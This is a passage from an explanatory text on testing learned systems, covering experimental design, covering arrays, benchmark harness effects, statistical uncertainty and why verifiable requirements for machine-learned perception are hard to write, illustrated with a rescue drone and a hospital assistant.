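*Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) distinguishes these things more clearly. Its scheme has separate headings for the software under test, the goal, the inputs and the *oracles*, which are whatever the tester uses to determine the right answer.

O'Brien's survey also describes a factor in the test procedure itself. When evaluators score each answer as a pass or a fail, the usual statistics assume that one trial does not affect the next. But an earlier question that is still in a chatbot's conversation can affect its next answer, so the order of the questions becomes a factor. The hospital's testers should start a new conversation for each question, unless patients will ask several in a row. In that case, they should test the whole conversation.

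The survey lists candidate factors but doesn't rank them by the size of their effects. The hospital still has to test whether typing errors matter more than poor scans.

### Factors that people overlook

All the sources so far depend on someone recognising that a condition might matter. But a learned model can respond to features that a person would ignore, so testers can easily leave them off the list.

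One cause is a *shortcut*, a feature that goes along with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. Zech and colleagues, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), trained networks on X-rays from two hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, against about 1 per cent from the other. A network could therefore do well by recognising the hospital, and networks could identify the source of an X-ray more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A network's score was the chance that it ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third. An evaluator who tested only at the first two would have missed the drop.

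People don't reliably notice when a classifier relies on a shortcut, even when they look at the pictures it classified. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions, including its mistakes, to 27 people who had studied machine learning. Only 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After the researchers highlighted the parts of each picture that had led to the prediction, 25 mentioned it.

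The drone could have a shortcut too. Suppose the volunteers in the training pictures all wore a yellow tracking beacon on their backs. The network might learn to find yellow beacons. The volunteers in the test searches wear the same beacons, so the drone would pass, then fail to find a lost walker without one. The service can check for this by hiding the beacon in a pocket on half of the searches.

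With language models, the layout of a prompt can matter as much as its content. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues changed details such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between parts of a prompt, without changing its meaning. The largest difference in accuracy they found between layouts was 76 percentage points, for LLaMA-2-13B. That is an extreme result from a model that is now old, so it is a poor guide to the typical effect today, but it is a good reason to try several layouts before reporting a score.

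Chance in training can also be a factor. Developers start training with a *random seed*, a number that determines, among other things, the order of the training examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), trained the same language model 100 times on the same data, changing only the seed. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs in which the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On these pairs, scores ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

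A customer who buys a frozen system gets one such copy, and a standard test may not show whether it is a good one. Many language models also pick words partly at random when they answer. O’Brien suggests repeating some prompts and checking whether the answers switch between acceptable and unacceptable. Ten summaries may be worded differently and all be acceptable.

Researchers have also built tools that search for overlooked factors. *Domino* (Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2022) describes one that uses labelled pictures and a network's predictions for them. It groups similar pictures on which the network makes similar mistakes, then proposes a description of each group in words. For the drone, such a tool might propose "people beside water". When the researchers tested it on 1,235 groups of failures that they already knew about, it found only 36 per cent of them, though that was 12 percentage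 points more than earlier methods found.

Such a search can also find groups whose high miss rates arose by chance. Suppose the drone's network misses 10 per cent of people at random, and a tool examines 200 unrelated groups of 20 pictures. About nine of the groups will show a miss rate of 25 per cent or more. The testers should check each group the search finds on new pictures before accepting it.

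The Department of Defense recommends a related method that searches a simulation instead of a collection of pictures. The software automatically varies the simulated conditions to find where the system's behaviour changes sharply, and real trials then focus on those conditions. The method needs a sufficiently realistic simulation, and it can't find factors that the simulation leaves out, such as sheep that confuse the drone.

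### The test harness

A language model needs a *harness* to play a game or edit a file. The harness is a program that gives the model its task, carries out its actions and controls how much of the earlier conversation it can see. Results from 2026 show that the harness can change a score more than most of the factors evaluators vary on purpose, though they may regard it as part of the equipment.

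ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol scored so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarise old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

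OpenAI ran this comparison itself and benefits from a higher score. In September, though, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, also found a large effect. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a newer model's scores on non-public games with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. The testers also varied the reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it acts.

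| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reported both headline scores on 3 September. Each is the best result from its harness, but the two come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7 per cent without the custom adapter and 98.6 per cent with it.

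The table shows a strong interaction. Reasoning effort moves the score by 45 percentage points with the Standard harness but by only about 3 with the Provider Adapter, so an evaluator who used only the adapter would conclude that effort hardly matters. The choice of effort levels matters too. With the Standard harness, the model did worse at low effort than at none, so an evaluator who tried only those two levels would conclude that reasoning lowers the score.

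TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many press reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, though the two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Astra, the newer model, is still far ahead, but part of the reported gap came from the change of harness.

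Which harness to use depends on the decision. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. It now publishes both scores with labels. A company about to buy a product should test it with the harness that comes with it, since the company's staff will use that one.

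The drone's network also has a harness. On the developer's bench, a program feeds it sharp still pictures, but on the hill it receives compressed video over a radio link. If a rival supplier quotes a better detection rate, the service should first ask what kind of pictures the rival's network was tested on.

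## How can a test show which factors matter when there are too many combinations?

The rescue service plans to vary five factors, two of them at three levels, which makes 72 combinations. Each new factor at least doubles that number. Suppose the service cuts every factor to two levels and adds five more:

| | Factor | Low level (−1) | High level (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cover | In the open | Half under a bush |
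| 2 | Light | Noon | Dusk |
| 3 | Height of flight | 30 m | 120 m |
| 4 | Clothing | Bright | Dull |
| 5 | Operator's time on shift | First hour | Fourth hour |
| 6 | Posture | Sitting | Lying |
| 7 | Ground | Grass | Rock |
| 8 | Movement | Waving | Still |
| 9 | Drone's speed | Slow | Fast |
| 10 | Slope | Gentle | Steep |

Ten two-level factors make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. At four searches a day, the service would need 256 days to fly each combination once. It can test only a small number of them, and the best ones to choose depend on whether it wants to measure each factor's effect or find combinations that make the drone fail.

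### The equation behind the test

Statisticians code the low level of each factor as −1 and the high level as +1, then describe the outcome with an equation:

*y* = *β*₀ + Σ *β*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *β*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ + … + *ε*

Here *y* is the number of minutes to a confirmed find, *β*₀ is the average over all combinations, *x*ᵢ is the level of factor *i*, and *ε* is chance variation. The *main effect* of a factor is the change in *y* when the factor goes from its low to its high level, averaged over the other factors. It equals 2*β*ᵢ. If *β* for light is 3, searches at dusk take 6 minutes longer on average. The terms with two *x*'s are the two-factor interactions, and the dots stand for interactions of three or more factors. Ten factors have 10 main effects, 45 two-factor interactions, 120 three-factor interactions and 848 interactions of higher order.

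For a pass/fail outcome, this equation could predict a success rate above 100 per cent. Analysts therefore apply it to the logarithm of the odds, where *p* is the probability of success:

ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = *β*₀ + Σ *β*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *β*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ + …

Adding 1 to the right-hand side raises a success rate of 50 per cent to 73, but one of 95 per cent only to 98. An interaction can therefore be large on one scale and small on the other. In ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra, raising the reasoning effort from none to maximum added 27.5 percentage points with the Standard harness and 1.9 with the Provider Adapter. In log odds, the gains are 1.13 and 0.88, so much of the difference arises because the adapter's score was already close to 100. (ARC Prize's score is not a pass rate, so this is only an illustration.)

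### How a smaller test mixes up effects

A *full factorial design* runs every combination, and a *fractional factorial design* runs a planned part of them. NIST's *Fractional factorial designs*, from the engineering statistics handbook of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives eight results for three factors, then estimates the main effects from only four of them:

| Run | X1 | X2 | X3 | X1 × X3 | Result |
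|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 33 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 57 |
| 6 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 51 |
| 7 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 59 |

To estimate the main effect of X2, the tester subtracts the average of the two runs at its low level, 42, from the average of the two at its high level, 58, and gets 16. But the X1 × X3 column has the opposite sign from the X2 column in every run, so an interaction between X1 and X3 could have produced the same difference. Statisticians call this *confounding*, or aliasing.

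NIST remarks that the other four runs would give similar estimates. On its own numbers, that is true for X1 but badly wrong for X2:

| Main effect | All eight runs | Runs 1, 4, 6, 7 | Runs 2, 3, 5, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 8.5 | 8 | 9 |
| X2 | 1.5 | 16 | −13 |
| X3 | 6.5 | 10 | 3 |

With all eight runs, the effect of X2 is 1.5 and the interaction between X1 and X3 is −14.5. In the first half of the runs, the estimated effect of X2 is its effect minus the interaction, or 1.5 + 14.5 = 16. In the second half, it is the effect plus the interaction, or 1.5 − 14.5 = −13. Two testers who ran one half each would both have reported X2 as the most important factor, when it is the least important, and they would have disagreed about whether it raises or lowers the result.

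NIST states that using half the runs requires interactions to be negligible compared with the main effects. The tester can't check this from the four runs.

### Thirty-two searches for ten factors

Statisticians grade fractional designs by *resolution*. At resolution III, main effects are mixed with two-factor interactions, as in the example above. At resolution IV, main effects are not mixed with two-factor interactions, but some of those interactions are mixed with one another. At resolution V, two-factor interactions are not mixed with one another either. For ten two-level factors, NIST lists one resolution V design with 128 runs, two resolution IV designs with 64 and 32 runs, and one resolution III design with 16 runs.

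To build the 32-run design, the service writes out all 32 combinations of the first five factors. It then sets posture in each search by multiplying the codes for cover, light, height and clothing. If those codes are +1, −1, +1 and +1, the product is −1, and the volunteer sits. The service sets each of the last four factors by multiplying a different set of four codes. It then shuffles the order of the searches, keeping noon searches at noon and dusk searches at dusk.

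Every factor is at its high level in 16 searches and at its low level in the other 16. By the earlier formula, 16 searches at each level are about enough to notice a difference of one standard deviation. The service can therefore test all ten factors with that sensitivity in the same 32 searches, rather than flying 320 to test them one at a time.

The interactions are less clear because the usual 32-run design has only 21 estimates for 45 two-factor interactions. Twenty of the estimates each combine two interactions, and the other combines five. For example, one estimate combines light × clothing with ground × speed. If that estimate is large, dull jackets may be especially hard to see at dusk, or speed may matter more over rock. The service has to fly more searches to find out which.

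### Covering arrays

To answer a simpler question, such as whether any combination of conditions makes the drone's software crash, the service can use a *covering array*. This is a list of tests in which every combination of levels of any two factors (or three, or more) appears at least once.

With ten two-level factors, there are 45 pairs of factors and four combinations of levels for each pair, or 180 in all. Six tests cover them. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give a rule for building the list by hand. Set every factor low in the first test. In the other five tests, set each factor high three times, using a different choice of three tests for each factor. There are exactly ten ways to choose three tests out of five:

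| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − |
| 2 | + | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| 3 | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | + | + | − |
| 4 | + | − | − | + | + | − | + | + | − | + |
| 5 | − | + | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + |
| 6 | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + |

Each factor is high in a different set of three of the five tests after the first. Any two of these sets share at least one test, so any two factors are high together at least once. Because the sets differ, each factor is also high at least once while the other is low. Both are low in the first test.

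Each of the 120 triples of factors has 8 combinations of settings, making 960 in total. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, cover them all with 13 tests. Lawrence and colleagues put the minimum at 12, but one extra run hardly matters to a tester. They put the minimum for covering every combination of four factors at 24. NIST describes its published array sizes as upper bounds.

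A covering array needs few tests because it doesn't measure each factor's effect. The six-test array gives only six results, which are too few to estimate ten main effects separately. It also works best when a bad combination causes a failure every time. If a combination makes the drone miss a person half the time, and the array includes it once, the testers have an even chance of missing the problem. When a test fails, they still have to find the cause among the 45 pairs it contains. NIST (2016) contrasts traditional experiments, in which a few factors raise or lower a continuous result, with software tests, in which many inputs determine the path through a program and the result is a pass or a fail. The search drone has both ordinary software and a neural network, so the service has reasons to use both methods.

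| Design | Searches | Days | What the service can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | 1,024 | 256 | All main effects and interactions | What happens between the levels |
| Fractional, resolution IV | 32 | 8 | Main effects, if interactions of three or more factors are small | Which of the mixed interactions is real |
| Covering array for triples | 13 | 3¼ | Whether any three levels together cause a repeatable failure | The size of each effect |
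| Covering array for pairs | 6 | 1½ | Whether any two levels together cause a repeatable failure | The size of each effect; about a third of the triples |

### Whether the assumptions hold for learned models

Fractional designs work well if few factors matter, interactions of three or more factors are small, and the outcome changes smoothly between the tested levels. NIST explains that two-level designs assume the outcome follows a straight line between the low and high levels. Testers can detect a curve by adding *centre points*, which are runs with the numerical factors set halfway. They need more levels to measure the curve, but ten factors at three levels make 59,049 combinations. According to NIST, modelling an industrial process very rarely requires anything more complicated than a curve with one bend.

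Evaluators can't assume that a learned model's performance changes smoothly between tested settings. An evaluator who tested GPT-6 Astra with the Standard harness only at no reasoning effort and at maximum effort would infer that scores rise steadily between the two, and would miss the dip at low effort. For some factors, such as prompt layout, smooth change isn't even possible because there is no halfway point between two layouts.

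These cases don't show how common sudden jumps are, but they are a good reason to check the fitted equation before relying on it. The service can fly a few extra searches under conditions the design left out, such as 75 metres, and compare the times with the equation's predictions. If the equation predicts 14 minutes but the drone repeatedly takes 40, the service shouldn't use the equation to predict times for other untested conditions.

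Covering arrays can be used even when the outcome does not vary smoothly between the chosen levels, but they assume that a failure involves only a few factors. Evidence from ordinary software supports this assumption. Kuhn and colleagues report that, in a NASA distributed database, a single input value triggered 67 per cent of the failures, combinations of up to two values accounted for 93 per cent, and combinations of up to three for 98 per cent. In the other systems they plot, which include medical devices, a browser and a server, failures involved at most four to six values. The researchers call the results "not conclusive" and warn that testing only pairs may miss 10 to 40 per cent of faults or more.

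This pattern makes sense in hand-written code. A programmer might write a branch that runs when pressure is below 10 and, inside it, a faulty branch that runs when volume is above 300. The program fails only when both conditions hold, so testing every pair of factors will find the fault if the tests include suitable values. A neural network doesn't have a separate written branch for each case, and its output can depend on thousands of pixels at once. Nobody appears to have made a similar count for learned models, so testers who apply the limit of six to the drone's network are relying on an unproven assumption.

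### Comparing training data with test data

Testers can also use combinations to examine data that somebody else collected. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* points out that any set of tests covers some of the possible combinations, even if nobody planned it to. *Combinatorial coverage* is the share of possible combinations of *t* factor levels that appear in the data. The six searches in the array above cover every pair, for a coverage of 1, and 660 of the 960 possible triples, for a coverage of 0.69.

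For machine learning, it is often more useful to compare two sets of data with each other. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) describes *set difference combinatorial coverage* (SDCC), a measure designed for this:

SDCC = combinations in the test data but not in the training data ÷ combinations in the test data

It is 0 if the training data contain every combination in the test, and 1 if they contain none. Suppose the drone's training pictures cover only four situations, and the service tests two:

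| Data | Light | Ground | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Noon | Grass | Bright |
| Training | Noon | Grass | Dull |
| Training | Dusk | Grass | Bright |
| Training | Noon | Rock | Bright |
| Test | Noon | Grass | Bright |
| Test | Dusk | Rock | Dull |

Every level in the test also appears in the training pictures, so checking one factor at a time finds no gap. But the two test situations contain six pairs of levels, and three of them never appear in training: dusk with rock, dusk with dull clothing, and rock with dull clothing. The SDCC for pairs is therefore 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5.

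If the SDCC is 0, a good test score is no evidence that the network copes with new pairs of conditions. The service can also compare the training pictures with video from real searches. A high SDCC is then a sign that the drone is working in situations the developer didn't prepare it for.

*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) reports that Lanus and colleagues used SDCC to analyse failures in machine learning and found that a data set with greater coverage produced a better model. The paper is one of several that build on SDCC.

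The finding fits the idea behind the measure, but the missing combinations may not explain the whole difference. A data set with more combinations is usually more varied in other ways. The measure also depends on the labels. If nobody recorded that every volunteer wore a yellow beacon, the SDCC can be 0 even though the network detects only beacons.

### Testing in stages

The service can choose its searches in batches, using the results of one batch to help decide the next. This is called *sequential testing*. When there are many factors, NIST recommends starting with a screening design to pick out the few with large main effects, then studying those in more detail.

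Suppose the 32 searches show that cover, light and height matter most. They already include all eight combinations of those three factors, four times each, so the service would learn more by trying new levels than by repeating the old ones. Adding a third level for each factor (only the legs showing, night, and 75 metres) makes 27 combinations. Testing each once brings the total to 59 searches, or about 15 days.

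The service could drop a factor too early. Dull clothing might slow the search at noon but speed it up at dusk, so its average effect would be close to zero. Before dropping a factor, the testers should look at the estimates for interactions as well as main effects. They should also include a few levels of the dropped factors in the second batch to check that dropping them was right.

Testers also need to decide in advance when to stop. If they check for a difference after each of five equal batches, accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm each time, and stop at the first significant result, the overall risk rises to about 14 per cent. Stricter limits for repeated checks can keep the overall risk at 5 per cent, but testers have to adopt them before the first batch.

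### Searching a simulation

A computer can simulate flights for all 1,024 combinations overnight and can also try values between the levels. In the search method that the Department of Defense recommends, the software runs a first set of simulated flights and scores how close each came to failure, for example by using the network's confidence score for detecting a person. It then tries new conditions close to those that produced the worst results, and repeats this until it has mapped where the drone begins to fail.

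The simulation may be wrong, though, and the search makes this problem worse. The software looks for the conditions with the worst results, so it tends to select those where a flaw in the simulation produces bad results. If the simulated bracken has an odd texture that causes the network to make errors, the search will keep returning to bracken, although real bracken may cause no trouble.

The service can check the simulation by flying some of the simulated cases for real. It should include cases where the simulated drone succeeded and cases where it failed. Suppose the real drone fails in 12 of 20 searches where the simulation predicted failure. If it fails in only 2 of 20 where the simulation predicted success, the agreement looks useful. If it fails in 12 of those as well, the simulation doesn't help the service choose between the two groups. Even good agreement applies only to conditions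 like those flown, so the service has to repeat the check in snow before relying on simulation results for snow.

### Repeated and related questions

An evaluator of the hospital's assistant can ask it 1,024 versions of a question in minutes, without a simulation or a reduced design. The remaining work is judging the answers. Kuhn and colleagues make the same point about ordinary software, where 1,000 test inputs do little to help a tester who doesn't know the correct outputs.

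Repeating questions can also make a score look more precise than it is. Suppose the evaluator asks 100 questions ten times each, and the assistant always gets the same 70 right and the same 30 wrong, for a score of 70 per cent. If the evaluator treats the 1,000 answers as independent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. But the repeats add no information about how the assistant would do on other questions. As an estimate of that, the score has a margin of about 9 points, the same as if the evaluator had asked each question once.

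The right margin depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication summarised in NIST's *New Report* (2026), separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. In the example, the benchmark accuracy is 70 per cent with no visible uncertainty, because the assistant never changes its answers. The 9-point margin applies to the generalized accuracy. NIST found that some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a ranking on one benchmark may not hold for new questions of the same kind.

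With *J* questions and *R* answers to each, the uncertainty of the generalized accuracy has two parts:

(standard error)² = *σ*²_between ÷ *J* + *σ*²_within ÷ (*J* × *R*)

The first part comes from differences between questions, and the second from inconsistent answers to the same question. Repeating each question more times reduces only the second part. NIST gives an example of two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83 per cent. The models answered each question more consistently on word problems about tables of penguins than on judging whether arguments were logically valid, but their results varied more from one question to another. An evaluator would therefore gain more from repeats on the validity task.

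NIST recommends considering a *generalized linear mixed model*, which estimates the sizes of both kinds of variation together. For the hospital, the logistic equation would become

ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + *b*(question) + *c*(leaflet)

where *x*₁ might be a typing error and *x*₂ a poor scan. These are *fixed effects*, which the evaluator chose to study. The terms *b* and *c* are *random effects*, which let some questions and some leaflets be harder than others. The leaflet term matters because ten questions about one badly written leaflet will tend to fail together, so they are worth fewer than ten separate questions. The same kind of model suits the drone, with terms for the operator and for the day, since all four searches on a misty day share the mist.

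NIST applied statistical mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simpler methods, often with narrower margins of error. They also estimated how hard each question was. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. An evaluator who used the writers' labels as the levels of a "difficulty" factor would therefore have been varying something other than how hard the questions were for the models.

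The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, usually including that the random effects follow a bell curve. NIST says that evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data. They can't use the model to check whether the test questions resemble those the assistant will face. If the hospital's staff wrote all 100 questions from the leaflets, even a correct margin of 9 points applies only to further questions written by staff, and patients may ask different ones.

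## Why are verifiable requirements hard to write for learned behaviour?

Even with a well-designed test, the rescue service has to compare the results with a requirement, and the drone's requirement is still "The drone shall detect people." A requirement is *verifiable* if its readers can agree, before the test, on an affordable procedure and on which results would count as a pass. The pump's requirement is verifiable because any competent tester with a flow meter would reach the same verdict. Testers could disagree about whether a drone meets the requirement "The drone shall be reliable", because one might count crashes and another missed walkers, so that requirement is not verifiable.

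The hard part is writing a requirement that a test can check and that also describes the system people want. A verifiable requirement can still be useless. For example, the service could require the network to find 95 per cent of the people in a particular file of pictures. A computer could check that in minutes, but a network that had memorised the file would pass.

### The argument from the missing rule

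According to the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems, a set of requirements should in theory allow a company that had no part in writing them to build an acceptable system, and allow a test organisation to work out which tests to run. In practice, the department says, this is manageable for hardware, power and communications but often not for autonomous behaviour.

For learned behaviour, there is an argument that it can't be done completely even in theory:

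1. A complete requirement says which behaviour is acceptable in every situation within the operating domain, clearly enough for one stranger to build the system and another to test it.
2. Developers use machine learning where nobody can write the rule that leads from the input to the right output. For example, nobody knows how to write a rule that decides from the brightness of each pixel whether a picture of a hillside contains a person.
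3. If somebody could write the complete requirement for the network, a programmer could turn it into code, and the developer wouldn't need to train anything.
4. So no complete requirement exists for the behaviour that the developer had to train, and the tester has no complete rule to test against.

Describing a right answer is often easier than producing one, although step 3 assumes the two are equally hard. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, though solving it may take an hour. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) distinguishes perception from control on this point, because engineers can usually state precisely what they want from a learned controller. If a network flew the drone, the service could require it to hover within 1 metre of a chosen point and check this with a position sensor, even though nobody had written the rule for moving the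 rotors. The argument is much stronger for recognising people in pictures, where the only known way to check an answer is to have a person look or to know in advance who is there.

Step 4 also leaves the tester something to check. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) suggests that the examples used to train a system, if they come with the right answers attached, could count as its detailed requirements. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) accepts that data may sometimes be the only way to specify a function, but adds that the data must then meet the standards for written requirements, including correctness, completeness and consistency.

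A set of pictures can't be a complete requirement, because it gives the right answer only for those pictures. McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of a language model on the same examples. All the copies would have met a requirement written as a set of examples about equally well, yet they differed widely on sentences with the subject and object swapped.

Testers can also check rules that cover part of the behaviour, such as a ban on marking people outside the area the drone filmed. Useful requirements are therefore still possible for learned behaviour, even where the argument rules out a complete one.

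### A robot arm that must not touch anything

The Department of Defense gives an example of how such requirements go wrong. Engineers want a robot arm to avoid objects in its workspace while it picks up a tool, and their attempt to write this as a requirement tends to end in one of two ways.

Engineers can specify the behaviour in so much detail that they leave the designer nothing to decide. For example, they might require a robot arm never to touch objects and also to grasp a tool. The tool is an object, so no arm can meet both requirements. If they instead forbid contact with a list of objects, the arm may hit anything they left off the list, such as a visitor's coffee cup.

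In the other, they strike out each statement about behaviour as "untestable" or "not specific enough" until only the most general one remains. The designer then has to guess what the arm should do when a rag lies across the tool.

An exception for the tool may not be enough to resolve the contradiction, because the arm might also have to touch the table under the tool or push the rag aside. It still shouldn't push aside a hand. Whether a contact is acceptable depends on the situation, so the engineers have to describe the situations as well as the contact.

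This example is hypothetical, and the department partly blames engineers who don't specialise in autonomy. Specialists would presumably avoid the contradiction, but they couldn't list everything that might be on the table.

### Defining a pedestrian

*Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (Rahimi, Guo and colleagues, 2019) uses "pedestrian" as its example of a concept that is hard to specify. The *White Paper* starts with a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot". Under this definition, a car would not have to recognise someone in a wheelchair, so the *White Paper* suggests writing "person" instead. That is closer to the intention, but engineers still have to decide whether it includes a cyclist, a passenger visible through a bus window and a life-size figure on a poster.

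*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that defining a person as something with a head, a torso, arms and legs doesn't help, because nobody can specify those parts either. A rule for finding a leg in a picture is no easier to write than a rule for finding a person. The words in the requirement have no fixed connection to the pixels that the network receives, which the paper calls the *grounding problem*.

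Rahimi and colleagues propose building an agreed benchmark for each such concept and using it to find gaps in the training data and in the model. For the drone, the benchmark might reveal that the training pictures contain no children. It would help less with a picture of a boot sticking out of a bush, where the question is whether a boot counts as a person.

On the hillside, it is clear what counts as a person. The service can require the drone to place a mark within 20 metres of each hidden volunteer, and can check this with a tracking beacon. Defining "person" is difficult mainly when the service writes a requirement for the network alone, which has to connect the word with patterns in a picture.

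### An operating domain with no complete list

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) includes the requirements for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that uses machine learning to recognise pedestrians. One is that the recognition component "shall perform as required in all situations" that the car may encounter within its operating domain. Nobody can list or test all of those situations.

Three further requirements are that the component identifies pedestrians whatever their upright pose, size or appearance. The pose requirement came from earlier guidance, and a formal inspection of the document led to the other two. The inspection improved the list, but there is no way to know what another inspection would have added.

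SMIRK's designers also limited it to upright people. The narrower domain is easier to test, but the requirements don't cover someone who has fallen in the road. The Department of Defense warns that simplifying a requirement by limiting its conditions may make it inadequate, and that nobody can know the details of every scenario when writing the requirements.

The mountain rescue service could spend weeks listing postures, clothes and weather, and still forget the foil blanket that a sensible walker carries. Foil hides much of a person's body heat from a thermal camera. Even if the service adds foil blankets, the list could still miss other cases, such as a walker inside an orange survival bag.

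### Who knows the right answer?

The pump's testers can rely on a meter, and a payroll program's testers can work out a payslip by hand. Learned components often lack such a *test oracle*, a source of right answers. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (2023) gives the lack of answers known in advance as a reason testable requirements are hard to write for these components.

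A program that could reliably detect whether any picture contains a person would be a good oracle for the drone's network, but if one existed, the service would buy it instead of the network. Without one, people have to label the pictures. At ten seconds each, labelling 100,000 frames takes 278 hours, or about seven working weeks.

The people who label the frames also make mistakes. Suppose the network must classify 98 per cent of frames correctly, and it agrees with the labels on 97 per cent. If 2 per cent of the labels are wrong, the network's true error rate could be as low as 1 per cent, if it was right wherever the labels were wrong, or as high as 5 per cent, if it repeated all the labellers' mistakes. The test can't show whether the network meets the requirement, however many frames it includes, so the service would have to get better labels first.

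The testers can avoid this problem by creating situations where they already know the right answer, as they do when they hide a volunteer. They can't do this in a real search. If the drone flies over a gully and marks nothing, and nobody ever finds the missing walker, the service will never learn whether the drone missed her.

The hospital's assistant could give many good answers to a worried patient who asks about side effects, so the evaluator can't compare its reply with a single correct one. Two nurses might agree on every fact in the leaflet but disagree about whether the reply would frighten the patient. Before testing the assistant, the hospital has to specify whose judgement counts and what happens when the judges disagree.

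### Sharp changes between neighbouring inputs

Unlike the pump, a learned model can react sharply to a tiny change in its input. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* cites a 2017 BBC report about programs that could be fooled by changing a single pixel.

Engineers can write a requirement against this in exact terms. If *f*(*x*) is the network's answer for picture *x*, they can demand that

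*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every picture *x*′ in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than *ε*

where *ε* is a small change in brightness. This is precise, but it is not yet a useful requirement. A network that never detects anyone meets it perfectly, because its answer never changes.

It also can't hold for all pictures. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255 and *ε* is 1. A tester could turn any picture into any other in at most 255 steps of this size, including a hillside with a walker into the same hillside without her. If the network's answer stayed the same at every step, it would be the same for both hillsides. So the engineers have to exempt pictures close to the point where the right answer changes, but they can't say where that point is without the definition of a person that they lacked.

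Trying every neighbour is impossible too. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels can have up to 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ neighbours at *ε* = 1, a number with 4,772 digits, because each pixel can go down by one, stay the same or go up by one. A mathematical proof can sometimes replace the trials, but somebody still has to choose *ε*.

In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) observed that nobody had systematically defined which changes count as small. They proposed measuring which changes people can handle and requiring the network to handle the same ones, and they demonstrated the method on an object detector. This gives engineers a reason for the limit they choose, at least for pictures that people are good at reading. The method is less clearly useful for the drone's thermal camera, because few people have much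 practice with thermal pictures.

### Goals that belong to the whole system

Seshia, a computer scientist, gives emergency braking as an example of a goal that engineers can state clearly. The car must brake when an obstacle is near so that it keeps a minimum distance, which can be measured. But the goal doesn't specify how good the neural network has to be, and the company that supplies the network needs to know that.

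Suppose the camera can first see a pedestrian at 40 metres, the car must stop at least 2 metres short, and the network examines ten frames a second. If *v* is the speed and *a* is the rate at which the brakes slow the car, the time left for recognising the pedestrian is

*t* = [40 − 2 − *v*² ÷ (2*a*)] ÷ *v*

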